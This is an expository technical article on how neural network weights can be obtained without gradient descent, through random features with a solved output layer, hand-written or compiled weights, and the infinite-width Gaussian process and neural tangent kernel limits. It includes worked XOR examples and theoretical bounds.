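# Building neural networks without gradient descent: when sampled, solved or hand-written weights match trained ones

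## What it means to build a network without gradient descent

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label. Engineers nearly always find the weights by gradient descent. They start from random values, measure the error on a set of examples, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, often repeating this many thousands of times. There are other ways to set the weights, and some are old. Frank Rosenblatt, who published the perceptron in 1958, described a network in 1962 whose middle layer had fixed random weights, so that only the last layer learned. A designer can also compute weights with a formula, or write them by hand when the task determines what they should be. Whether such weights do as well as trained ones depends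 on the task, the size of the network and the standard used to compare them.

### The two-layer network and gradient descent

The smallest network that raises the question has one hidden layer between input and output:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the m terms is a hidden unit, and m is the width of the network. Unit j multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products to get wⱼ·x, adds a constant bⱼ called the bias, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to the total. A popular choice is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of the hidden units are the network's features. The last layer multiplies each feature by an output weight aⱼ and adds up the results. The wⱼ and bⱼ together are the hidden weights.

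Without σ, the expression would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs. In the late 1980s, several mathematicians proved that with σ and enough hidden units, the network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. This means that suitable weights exist, but the theorems don't give a way to find them.

Gradient descent is the usual answer. Take n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, and let the error L be the average of the squared differences (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Put all the weights into one long list v and repeat

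v ← v − η∇L(v)

where ∇L(v) lists the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. One round through the examples is an epoch. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input, supplies all the slopes at a cost not much above that of evaluating the network itself.

### Why the output layer has an exact solution

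Suppose that somebody has fixed the hidden weights. Each example then has m fixed features, and these fill a table Φ with n rows and m columns, whose entry in row i and column j is σ(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ). The network's predictions are Φa, a linear function of the output weights. Ridge regression looks for the a that minimises ‖Φa − y‖² + λ‖a‖²: the squared error plus a penalty, of strength λ, on large weights. This quantity is quadratic in a, so its graph is a bowl with a single lowest point, and at that point the slope is zero: Φᵀ(Φa − y) + λa = 0. Rearranging gives

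a = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy

where Φᵀ is the table with rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. Any λ above zero guarantees that the inverse exists. The formula needs no starting point or learning rate, and it takes one step of linear algebra. As λ shrinks towards zero it approaches the ordinary least-squares solution, which is the version in *An analysis of numerical issues in neural training by pseudoinversion* (2015): the hidden weights there come from a uniform random draw, stay as they are, and a single matrix computation yields the output weights.

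The hidden weights allow no such shortcut, because they sit inside σ. A very small problem is enough to see what goes wrong.

### XOR with weights nobody trained

XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No single weighted sum can compute it. For any weighted sum g with a bias, g(0,0) + g(1,1) equals g(0,1) + g(1,0), while XOR requires the left side to be 0 and the right side to be 2. Two hidden units suffice:

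f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁, x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Jurafsky and Martin (2024) present this network in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* and note that they simply stipulated its weights, whereas real networks learn theirs. The hidden layer maps both (0,1) and (1,0) to the features (1,0), which lets a weighted sum separate the cases. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) derives its own solution and points out that two ReLUs are the fewest that will work.

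Exchanging the two hidden units, so that the unit with bias −1 comes first, leaves the function unchanged, so the reordered weights are a second perfect solution. If the error were convex (bowl-shaped) in the hidden weights, averaging the two solutions would give another perfect one. The average instead gives both units the form ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − ½). Two identical units can do no more than one, and even the best output weights leave a total squared error of 1.64 over the four inputs, compared with 2 for a network that always outputs zero. The error is therefore higher between the two solutions than at either of them, so the problem is non-convex.

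Gradient descent can be slow or get stuck even on a tiny network. In *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025) trained an XOR network with two hidden units, nine adjustable numbers and a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function. At a learning rate of 0.1, the error hovered around 0.25 at first and converged towards zero only after about 70,000 epochs. They then held seven of the nine numbers at good values and let gradient descent adjust the other two. From some starting points it went straight to the solution, but from others it settled in a local minimum, where every small step increases the error. One run was still stuck after millions of epochs. Yang and colleagues were mapping the error surface and did not try to make training fast. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, converged much sooner.

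Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether k ReLU units can fit a given set of examples with zero error, even when each input has only two numbers. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that finding the weights that minimise the squared error of a single ReLU is also NP-hard. These are worst-case results that rely on examples constructed to be hard, and they hold when there are few units. Froese and Hertrich note that an exact fit always exists once there are at least as many units as examples.

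### The same problem with random hidden units

Suppose the hidden weights and biases are drawn at random between −1 and 1, giving the hidden units ReLU(0.6x₁ − 0.4x₂ + 0.1) and ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.2). Solving the output layer for XOR, with λ close to zero, gives output weights of 1.00 and 0.64. On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the network returns 0.23, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.62. With a cut-off at one half, it gets the first three right and the last one wrong. No other output weights give a lower squared error with these hidden units.

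Adding two more units from the same draw, ReLU(0.7x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 0.8) and ReLU(−0.3x₁ − 0.6x₂ + 0.5), gives four unknowns and four equations. Solving again gives output weights of 1.65, 1.13, −1.33 and −0.78, and the network returns 0, 1, 1, 0 apart from rounding. The hidden weights have not adapted to XOR, but the output layer now has enough different features to combine. A less lucky draw could still fail with four units. A unit that is zero on all four inputs contributes nothing, and units that are positive on all four are plain weighted sums there, so no number of them can express XOR. The remedy is a wider layer, and the required width can be worked out using random-feature theory.

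### Where hidden weights can come from

Sampling weights at random, as in this example, takes the least computation. The labels don't affect the hidden layer and are used only to solve for the output weights.

A formula applied to the data can do better with fewer units. One method projects every example onto a single direction, sorts the projections, and gives each unit a threshold at one of them. Substitution then gives the output weights one at a time. For XOR, the direction (1,1) places the examples at 0, 1 and 2 with labels 0, 1 and 0. Thresholds at 0 and 1 give the equations a₁ = 1 and 2a₁ + a₂ = 0, so the output weights are 1 and −2, as in the network worked by hand above. The direction (1,2) also fits the data but needs three units, so the choice of direction affects the network's size. For networks with two hidden layers, *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) proves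 that a polynomial-time algorithm finds weights that reproduce every training answer if the first hidden layer is wide enough.

When a task is a known program, no data is needed to find the weights. A person can write them, as with XOR, or a compiler can translate the program into weights. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) lists several such compilers, along with networks that researchers built by hand to store facts. Language models have also been used since November 2026, when Takehi, Teoh and colleagues had one write small game-playing networks directly (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*).

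The remaining source of weights is another trained network. The Neural Dynamics Group (2026) at Northeastern University built a model that generates complete sets of weights for several kinds of network, with no fine-tuning afterwards. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) compiles a plain-language description into a small neural program that runs locally. In such cases the new network isn't trained by gradient descent, but the network that produces it was. A fair estimate of the computation required has to include that training, divided across all the networks the producer makes.

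### Borderline cases

A construction is training-free if its hidden weights are sampled, computed from a formula or designed by hand, and its output layer needs at most a linear solve. Some methods are borderline cases.

A single gradient step from a random start still counts as building a network without gradient descent, because the step is a formula applied to the data. If the network's initial output is zero, the step changes wⱼ by a multiple of the sum, over all examples, of yᵢaⱼσ′(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ)xᵢ, where σ′ is the slope of σ. This sum is in effect an average of the inputs weighted by their labels. Someone who regards any use of the gradient as training will object, with some justification, so results that depend on one step should be identified as such wherever they appear. A second step depends on the result of the first, and after a few thousand steps the shortest description of the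 weights is the procedure that produced them.

Methods that alternate an exact linear solve with a formula for better features also count as building a network without gradient descent, even though they are iterative. They may differentiate the fitted predictor with respect to its inputs to find which inputs matter, but they never differentiate the error with respect to the weights, and they recompute the features in full each round.

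Searches that don't use derivatives differ from sampling, solving or hand-writing weights because they still train the network through many small changes, only choosing the direction in another way. Yang and colleagues also tried changing the XOR weights at random and keeping each change that lowered the error. *Derivative-Free Structured Updates for Muon* (2026) adapts Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, to settings where only the value of the error is available. It recovers information about the gradient by perturbing the weights and measuring the error.

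### Four meanings of "match"

Claims that untrained weights match trained ones often differ in what they compare.

The weakest comparison is training fit, the error on the examples used to set the weights. Any network with enough units can fit those examples perfectly, so a perfect fit alone shows little. The hand-written XOR network and the one with four random units agree on all four examples, but at the midpoint (½, ½) the hand-written network outputs 1 and the random one outputs 0.69. XOR doesn't define a right answer at the midpoint, but most real tasks do have right answers for inputs outside the training examples.

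Users usually care about test error, the error on new examples. Comparing test errors is fair only if both methods had the same number of training examples, and even then they may have had different information. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found that weights written by a language model for an unpublished game generalised better than weights learned in the same network from the same levels, but the language model also had the rules of the game.

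Size is the number of units or weights a method needs to reach a given error. On XOR, two well-chosen units did as well as the four randomly drawn units above. For inputs with thousands of numbers, the ratio of random to well-chosen units can be far larger.

Compute is the arithmetic needed to obtain the weights. Solving the output layer takes on the order of nm² + m³ operations, once, while gradient descent takes on the order of nmd operations per epoch. For XOR, solving takes far less compute, because it requires only one system of four equations, while gradient descent evaluates the network 280,000 times (70,000 epochs over four examples). With 100,000 hidden units, however, m³ alone is 10¹⁵, and the exact formula no longer saves compute.

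### Two meanings of "scaling"

Mathematicians who study scaling often take the width m to infinity, usually while keeping the set of examples fixed. Sums over random units then converge to averages, the randomness disappears, and exact statements become possible. The limit depends on how strongly one scales down the output as units are added. In the usual set-ups, dividing the sum by √m leaves each hidden weight almost unchanged during training, while dividing by m, with a suitably large learning rate, lets the hidden weights move.

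To engineers, scaling means increasing the number of examples, the size of the network and the compute together, and recording how the test error falls. Mathematical results about infinitely wide networks don't settle how well a method scales in this sense. For example, infinitely many random units with a solved output layer define one particular function for the four XOR examples, but we can't tell from that function how fast the error would fall on a harder task as the number of examples grew from a thousand to a million. A method can match gradient descent in the limit of infinite width, for a fixed set of examples, and still perform worse on large datasets at any practical width.

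## Random hidden weights with a solved output layer

Four random hidden units were enough for XOR. The number needed for a larger problem depends on the target function, the number of inputs and the distribution from which the weights are drawn.

### Random features and their kernel

The random features method draws weight vectors w₁, …, wₘ once from a chosen probability distribution, such as one that makes every weight an independent normal variable, and never changes them. The random features of an input x are the m numbers σ(wⱼ·x)/√m. Any bias is the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Dividing by √m only rescales the output weights.

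Multiplying the features of two inputs x and x′ pair by pair and adding the products gives

k̂(x, x′) = (1/m)[σ(w₁·x)σ(w₁·x′) + … + σ(wₘ·x)σ(wₘ·x′)]

This is an average over m random draws. As m grows, it approaches

k(x, x′) = E_w[σ(w·x)σ(w·x′)]

where E_w stands for the average over the whole distribution of weights. The function k is a kernel, a score for the similarity of two inputs.

The solved output layer depends on the features only through these scores. Ridge regression gives the output weights (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy, and multiplying out shows that they equal Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. The entry of ΦΦᵀ in row i and column j is k̂(xᵢ, xⱼ). Call this table K̂. For a new input x the network returns

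f(x) = α₁k̂(x₁, x) + … + αₙk̂(xₙ, x), with α = (K̂ + λI)⁻¹y

With k in place of k̂, this is kernel ridge regression. A network with infinitely many random units and a solved output layer is therefore a kernel method, and a finite one approximates it. (Gradient descent on very wide networks leads to a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel.)

One can also start from a kernel and look for random features whose product averages to it. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2s²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the inputs x and x′ move apart. The feature √2·cos(w·x + b) produces this kernel when each weight in w is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/s, and b is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. The product of the feature's values at x and x′ is cos(w·(x − x′)) + cos(w·(x + x′) + 2b). Averaging over b removes the second cosine, and averaging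 over w turns the first into the Gaussian kernel.

### Why the error falls as 1/√m

For the inputs x = (1, 0) and x′ = (0, 1), with ReLU units and standard normal weights, a unit with weights u and v contributes ReLU(u)·ReLU(v) to the average. Each factor has mean 1/√(2π), so the exact kernel value is 1/(2π), or about 0.159. A single unit's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.47 and is zero for three units in four.

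Averaging m independent draws divides the variance by m and the standard deviation by √m. With 100 units the typical error in the kernel value is 0.047, and with 10,000 units it is 0.0047. Each additional decimal digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many units. The number of inputs doesn't enter this calculation, which explains much of the method's early appeal.

The same argument applies to whole functions. Suppose the target is an average of hidden units, f(x) = E_w[a(w)σ(w·x)], where a(w) is the output weight of the unit with hidden weights w. A network of m randomly drawn units, with output weight a(wⱼ)/m on unit j, equals f on average. Its expected squared error is at most κ²E_w[a(w)²]/m if |σ(w·x)| never exceeds κ. Solving for the output weights instead can only improve the fit.

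### Which functions are cheap

Functions of this form with a finite E_w[a(w)²] make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. Several choices of a may give the same function f, so the norm ‖f‖ is the smallest possible value of √E_w[a(w)²]. The bound above then becomes κ²‖f‖²/m, so a function with a norm of 200 needs 10,000 times as many random units as one with a norm of 2 for the same guarantee.

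A larger norm also requires more examples. *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions* (Bach, 2015) gives a standard bound for kernel learning in which the error from limited data is proportional to the norm divided by the square root of the number of examples. If the norm is 100 times larger, keeping the bound the same therefore takes 10,000 times as many examples.

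For ReLU units with normal weights, any linear function u·x with ‖u‖ = 1 has norm 2, regardless of the number of inputs. The choice a(w) = 2w·u achieves this norm. By contrast, Celentano, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) point out in *Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models* that a target consisting of one hidden unit with a non-polynomial activation, such as ReLU, has infinite norm when inputs and weights are uniform on spheres.

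To see why, suppose we approximate a unit with weights w* using only the random units whose weights lie close to w*. If these make up a fraction p of the distribution, their output weights must be about 1/p, so E_w[a(w)²] is also about 1/p and grows without limit as we require a closer match. One random direction in six lies within 30 degrees of w* in two dimensions, but fewer than one in 10³⁰ does in 100 dimensions.

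Smoothness also helps describe the functions that need few random units. Bach shows that for ReLU units and inputs on a sphere, the RKHS is a Sobolev space, whose members have a certain number of square-integrable derivatives. His formula gives 2 derivatives for two-dimensional inputs and 51 for 100-dimensional ones. A ReLU has a kink, so it has far fewer than 51. In high dimensions, then, the guarantee of order 1/m applies only to very smooth functions, which excludes many simple networks.

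### How many features for n examples

An exact kernel method needs the full table of n² scores and about n³ operations to solve for α. Random features cut this to a table of nm numbers and about nm² operations, which helps only if m can stay well below n. Early theory was discouraging because Rahimi and Recht's 2008 bound on the test error had one term that shrank as 1/√n and another as 1/√m, so balancing them required as many features as examples.

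Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, proved that ridge regression can use far fewer random features than training examples and still have the same error guarantee as exact kernel ridge regression. They assumed that features and labels are bounded and that the RKHS contains a best predictor f*. With n training examples and a penalty of order 1/√n, a number of features proportional to √n·log n keeps the expected squared error on new examples within order 1/√n of the error of f*. No method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

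For a million examples, √n·log n is about 14,000, ignoring constants. The table shrinks from 10¹² numbers to 1.4 × 10¹⁰, and the work falls from 10¹⁸ operations to about 2 × 10¹⁴.

This result shows that the error bound for random features falls at the same rate as the bound for a kernel method. It doesn't compare random features with a network trained by gradient descent, and if the target lies far outside the RKHS, even f* may predict badly. Matching the kernel method's actual test error, instead of a worst-case rate, can take more features. Celentano and colleagues cite a proof that slightly more than n features, on the order of n·log n, are often enough.

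On easier problems, where the target is especially smooth or the RKHS is small, kernel ridge regression can learn faster than 1/√n, but matching that rate can take more random features. In one such case, Rudi and Rosasco's bound requires about n features to reach an error of order 1/n. They had no proof that so many are necessary, and suspected that the requirement was high because the features were sampled without regard to the data.

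### Sampling by leverage scores

If 99 of 100 candidate features are copies of one another, ten uniform draws will miss the odd one about 90% of the time. A leverage score measures how hard it is to reproduce a feature from the others. If φⱼ is the list of values of feature j on the data, its score is φⱼᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹φⱼ, where S is the sum of φφᵀ over all candidates. When λ is small and the copied feature and the odd one have unit length and are at right angles, each copy scores about 1/99 and the odd feature scores about 1. Sampling in proportion to the scores picks the odd feature on about half of the draws, so ten draws miss it about 0.1% of the time. Dividing each chosen feature by the square root of its sampling probability keeps the approximation to the kernel correct on average.

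Bach worked out how much this helps for a general kernel. A kernel and a distribution of inputs determine a series of basic functions e₁, e₂, … and positive numbers μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, the eigenvalues, such that k(x, x′) = μ₁e₁(x)e₁(x′) + μ₂e₂(x)e₂(x′) + …. The squared norm of eᵢ is 1/μᵢ, so functions with small eigenvalues have large norms. Let D be the sum of μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ) over all i, which is roughly the number of eigenvalues larger than λ. Bach proved that about D·log D features, sampled by leverage score, approximate every function of norm at most 1 with a squared error of at most 4λ.

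He also proved that any set of features of comparable size, however chosen, needs at least roughly as many features as there are eigenvalues above a fixed multiple of λ, apart from logarithmic factors, to approximate this class of functions equally well. Leverage-score sampling is therefore close to the best possible choice of fixed features for this class.

The savings depend on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. Bach's bounds for learning from n examples cover losses such as the one in logistic regression, and for a million examples, again without constants, they give:

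| Eigenvalues fall as | Features needed | For n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/i, the worst case | n·log n | 14 million |
| 1/i² | √n·log n | 14,000 |
| rⁱ, with r below 1 | (log n)² | 190 |

Rudi and Rosasco found a similar pattern for ridge regression. When the RKHS is small, a constant number of features matched to the data can be enough. In their worst case, using leverage scores doesn't reduce the number of features below the order of √n·log n.

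The scores are hard to compute. The exact formula involves an operator on an infinite-dimensional space, and the best distribution changes with λ, so reducing the error may require drawing new features. Bach proposed drawing N candidates from the original distribution, computing their scores and resampling, which takes on the order of N³ operations. If N has to be large, this can cancel the computation saved by using fewer features. The scores depend on the kernel and the inputs but not on the labels, so sampling by them gives a good set of features for the whole RKHS but does not help fit a target outside it.

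### Barron's comparison

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, asked how well m hidden units can do when they are free to depend on the target. His class of functions uses the Fourier representation, which writes f as a mixture of waves with different frequency vectors ω and strengths f̂(ω). Let

C = ∫|ω||f̂(ω)|dω

so that C is large for functions that contain strong, rapid oscillations. Barron proved that for every such function there is a network with m sigmoid units whose average squared error, over a ball of radius r, is at most (2rC)²/m. The exponent of m is the same for any number of inputs.

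His proof uses random features. Each wave of frequency ω depends on x only through the projection ω·x, so combinations of step functions of that projection can approximate it arbitrarily closely, and steep sigmoids can approximate the steps. The function f, minus its value at zero, is thus an average of sigmoid units with bounded output weights, over a distribution in which ω appears in proportion to |ω||f̂(ω)|. Drawing m units from that distribution gives an expected squared error of order 1/m, as in any Monte Carlo average. At least one draw must have an error no larger than the expected error, so a network of m units with that accuracy exists.

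Barron then considered features chosen before f is known. He allowed any m functions, random or designed, with the best possible output weights for each f. Over the same class of functions on the unit cube, the worst-case squared error is at least of order m^(−2/d), where d is the number of inputs.

The reason is a matter of counting. Take 2m cosine waves that are mutually orthogonal, so that none helps to represent another. Linear combinations of m features can capture, on average, at most half of the squared size of these waves, which leaves at least one wave with half of its size unmatched. Waves with whole-number frequencies up to F in each direction number about F^d, so it is possible to find 2m of them with frequencies of order m^(1/d). To stay within the class, a wave must have an amplitude of order C divided by its frequency. Squaring the amplitude gives m^(−2/d). Here are the two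 rates without their constants:

| Units m | Units chosen for the target, any d | Features fixed in advance, d = 2 | Features fixed in advance, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.76 |

With two inputs, the two rates are the same. That doesn't prove that fixed features are as good, because Barron's upper bound may not be tight there. The best known lower bound on the error of sigmoid networks was m^(−1−2/d), which is m^(−2) when d = 2. With 100 inputs, a network whose units are chosen for the target needs twice as many units to halve its error, while halving the lower bound for fixed features takes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many.

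The constants weaken this comparison at practical network sizes. Barron's lower bound contains a factor of 1/d² and a small numerical constant. With his proven values for the unit cube at d = 100, the error guaranteed for chosen units falls below the lower bound for fixed features only at about three billion units. The true gap may appear at much smaller sizes, but the theorem doesn't prove this. C can also grow exponentially with d, and then both approaches need enormous networks, although Barron lists many functions for which C grows only like √d or d.

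The 1/m rate for random features is consistent with Barron's lower bound because the rate includes a factor of ‖f‖² and, for any particular kernel, Barron's class contains functions whose norm is very large or infinite.

### A good distribution depends on the target

Ordinary random features are inefficient because their sampling distribution isn't fitted to the target function, not because they are random. Random sampling achieves Barron's upper bound when the weights are drawn from a distribution derived from the target's Fourier transform. If the target is a single wave, all the useful hidden weights point along one direction, and a distribution that spreads its draws over all directions wastes nearly all of them. Somebody who knew the direction could sample along it and solve the output layer as before.

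The proof also does not give a way to find the right units from data. Barron showed that one can add units one at a time, keeping the earlier hidden weights fixed, and still reach the 1/m rate. But each addition requires a search over the new unit's weights, and the error can have many local minima. He knew of no algorithm that provably solves the problem in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

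One could try keeping the fixed distribution and changing the penalty instead. Ridge regression penalises the average of a(w)², which becomes very large when a(w) has a spike at one set of weights. Penalising the average of |a(w)| avoids this problem. In the earlier example, the output weights were 1/p on a fraction p of the units, so the average of |a(w)| is 1 however small p becomes.

Celentano and colleagues studied the penalties in between, |a(w)|^p, where p is now a power from 1 to 2. For any fixed p above 1, they proved that a number of random features polynomial in n is enough to approximate the infinite-width solution. That number grows roughly as n² for p = 1.5 and as n⁶ for p = 1.1, and the exponent goes to infinity as p approaches 1. At p = 1 they proved that the learning problem is NP-hard under a randomised reduction. The feature counts are upper bounds, and they note that their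 bound isn't optimal for p = 2. Still, the hardness result at p = 1 means that no change of penalty makes the problem easy in general. Separate lower bounds apply to the number of examples that fixed features need.

### From Rosenblatt to extreme learning machines

In the early 1990s, three decades after Rosenblatt's network with fixed random units, Yoh-Han Pao and colleagues developed the random vector functional-link net. It adds direct connections from the inputs to the output, so the random units only have to supply the nonlinear part of the function.

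Rahimi and Recht came to random features from kernel methods. In 2007 kernel methods were among the strongest general-purpose learners, but they needed a table of n² scores for n training examples, which ruled them out for large datasets. Rahimi and Recht's random Fourier features replaced this table with a much smaller one. Their 2008 paper, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, treated random units as a learning method that did not need to start from a kernel.

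Guang-Bin Huang and colleagues popularised networks with random hidden weights and a least-squares output layer under the name "extreme learning machine". Critics objected that the method was old and didn't warrant a new name, citing work from the late 1980s on randomly placed hidden units. Huang replied that the methods differed in detail and that his work unified several kinds of network. Variants of the method are still used for time series and differential equations.

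### Several random layers

Adding more random layers changes the kernel, but it doesn't adapt the features to the labels. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (Schröder, Cui and colleagues, 2023) analyses networks with any fixed number of random layers and a ridge-regression output, in the limit where the number of examples, the number of inputs and the width of every layer grow in fixed proportions. This is closer to practice than sending only the width to infinity.

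In that regime, a random nonlinear layer can be treated as a random linear layer plus independent noise when calculating means and covariances. The linear part has coefficient κ₁ = E[ξσ(ξ)]/r, where ξ is a normal random variable with the same variance r as the layer's input, and the noise has variance E[σ(ξ)²] − rκ₁². For a ReLU shifted to have mean zero, the linear part accounts for 73% of the output variance and the noise for 27%. If every layer has the same proportions, only 21% of the variance after five layers comes from a linear function of the original input.

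Schröder and colleagues describe the effect of this noise as implicit regularisation, meaning that depth acts somewhat like a larger ridge penalty. This can help when the labels are noisy or the network nearly fits every example exactly, but it can hurt when the output layer needs the detail that the noise obscures. They prove an exact formula for the test error of ridge regression when the target function uses the same random layers as the learner. For other targets and losses, they conjecture a similar formula and support it with simulations.

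In *A Class of Random-Kernel Network Models*, Tian (2025) computes the inner layers exactly and samples only the last one. The kernel of one layer feeds into the units of the next, so a unit computes ReLU(k(v, x) + b) instead of ReLU(v·x + b). Tian builds a tent-shaped function of k(v, x) that has a small norm in the two-layer space. Because one-layer functions can be steep only if their norm is large, Tian derives that the ratio of samples needed with one layer to samples needed with two grows without limit.

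The size of that advantage is doubtful. Tian raises the bias to enlarge the ratio, but his proof treats two variance constants as fixed when both increase with the bias. In his ReLU example, their growth can cancel the gain. The sampling distribution also places a substantial share of its probability on exactly the three outer units that make up the target, so the example, like Barron's upper bound, relies on a distribution chosen using knowledge of the target.

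## The infinite-width limit in which gradient descent becomes a formula

Unlike the random-features method, gradient descent changes the hidden weights. For a very wide network with a common choice of scaling, there is still a formula for the result of training. The trained network is a kernel predictor, and solving one linear system gives its output.

### The untrained wide network

Take the two-layer network with the sum divided by √m,

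f(x) = (1/√m)[a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)]

and draw every weight, including the output weights, as an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Before training, f(x) is a scaled sum of m independent terms with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a normal one as m grows. The outputs at several inputs become jointly normal in the same way. A random function with this property at every finite set of inputs is a Gaussian process. Its covariance function K(x, x′) is the kernel E_w[σ(w·x)σ(w·x′)] that random features approximate.

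Radford Neal described the correspondence between infinitely wide random networks and Gaussian processes for one hidden layer in the mid-1990s. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) derived it for deep networks, and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proved convergence under broad conditions. In a deep network, each layer's covariance determines the next. If K_l is the covariance of the sums entering one layer of units, the next is K_{l+1}(x, x′) = E[σ(u)σ(v)], where σ is the activation function and u and v are jointly normal with mean zero, variances K_l(x, x) and K_l(x′, x′), and covariance K_l(x, x′).

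The limit is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), and it gives predictions without training. The random network serves as a Bayesian prior over the target, which is then conditioned on the labels y. The average prediction at a new input x is K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y, where X is the list of n training inputs, K(X, X) is the n by n table of scores between them, and K(x, X) is the row of scores between x and each of them. This is kernel ridge regression in the limit where the penalty shrinks to zero.

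### Linearising the network in its weights

Now let all the weights train. Put them into one list v, with starting values v₀, and write ∇f(x) for the list of slopes of the output at x with respect to each weight, taken at v₀. Near the starting point,

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f(x)·(v − v₀)

where f₀ is the untrained network. The right-hand side is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in x. It is a model with fixed features, one for each weight, and multiplying the features of two inputs and adding up gives its kernel:

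Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this kernel and gave it its name, usually shortened to NTK.

To see what it has to do with training, take the error to be half the sum of the squared differences and let the steps be so small that training runs continuously in a time t. The weights then change at the rate −Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ). The output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) times this, which is

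df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

An error at the example xᵢ therefore shifts the output at x in proportion to Θ(x, xᵢ). The equation holds for a network of any width if Θ is evaluated at the current weights. It is hard to solve in general because Θ changes as the weights change.

For the two-layer network, the slope with respect to aⱼ is σ(wⱼ·x)/√m, and the slopes with respect to wⱼ are aⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)x/√m. The kernel is therefore

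Θ(x, x′) = (1/m)Σⱼ[σ(wⱼ·x)σ(wⱼ·x′) + aⱼ²σ′(wⱼ·x)σ′(wⱼ·x′)(x·x′)]

The first product comes from training the output weights and averages to K, and the second comes from training the hidden weights. Both are averages over m independent units, so as m grows Θ approaches a function that doesn't depend on the random draw. Jacot and colleagues proved the same for deeper networks using the recursion Θ_{l+1} = Θ_l·K̇_{l+1} + K_{l+1}, which starts from Θ₁ = K₁. Here K̇ is defined by the same expectation as K, but with σ′ in place of σ.

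### Why the kernel stays constant

The factor 1/√m keeps the kernel close to its starting value during training. Every slope contains this factor, so each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√m. This changes each unit's contribution to the output by order 1/√m times 1/√m, or 1/m. Gradient descent moves the m units in a coordinated way, so these changes add up to a change of order 1 in the output, which is what fitting the labels requires. The kernel is an average over units that have each changed by only order 1/√m, so it changes by at most about that much. The error of the linear approximation is also of order 1/√m.

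This reasoning is circular as it stands, because the weights move little only if the error shrinks quickly, and the error shrinks quickly only if the kernel stays close to its starting value. We can avoid the circularity by supposing that the kernel does drift too far and considering the first moment when it does. Up to that moment the error has fallen exponentially, so the weights have moved by a bounded amount. In a wide enough network that amount is too small to have caused the drift, so the kernel never drifts too far. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote out the whole argument for two-layer networks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

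Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant when the layers become infinitely wide one after another. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that when all hidden layers have the same width m, the outputs of the network and its linear approximation differ by at most order 1/√m throughout training.

### The formula for the trained network

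With Θ constant, the errors on the training examples obey a linear equation, and the list of errors at time t is e^(−Θt) times the list at the start, where Θ stands for the table Θ(X, X). If all eigenvalues of the table are positive, every error shrinks to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that they are positive for distinct inputs of equal length and any non-polynomial activation that meets a mild smoothness condition. Adding up the changes at x from the start of training to the end gives

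f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

The last factor, y − f₀(X), contains the differences between the labels and the untrained network's outputs, which training has to correct. The inverse table turns these n differences into n coefficients, accounting for how correcting one example also shifts the output at similar ones. The row Θ(x, X) weights each coefficient by the new input's similarity to that example, and the sum is the correction at x. The term f₀(x) is the network's random output at x before training, part of which remains afterward. Without the two f₀ terms, the formula is kernel ridge regression with λ = 0.

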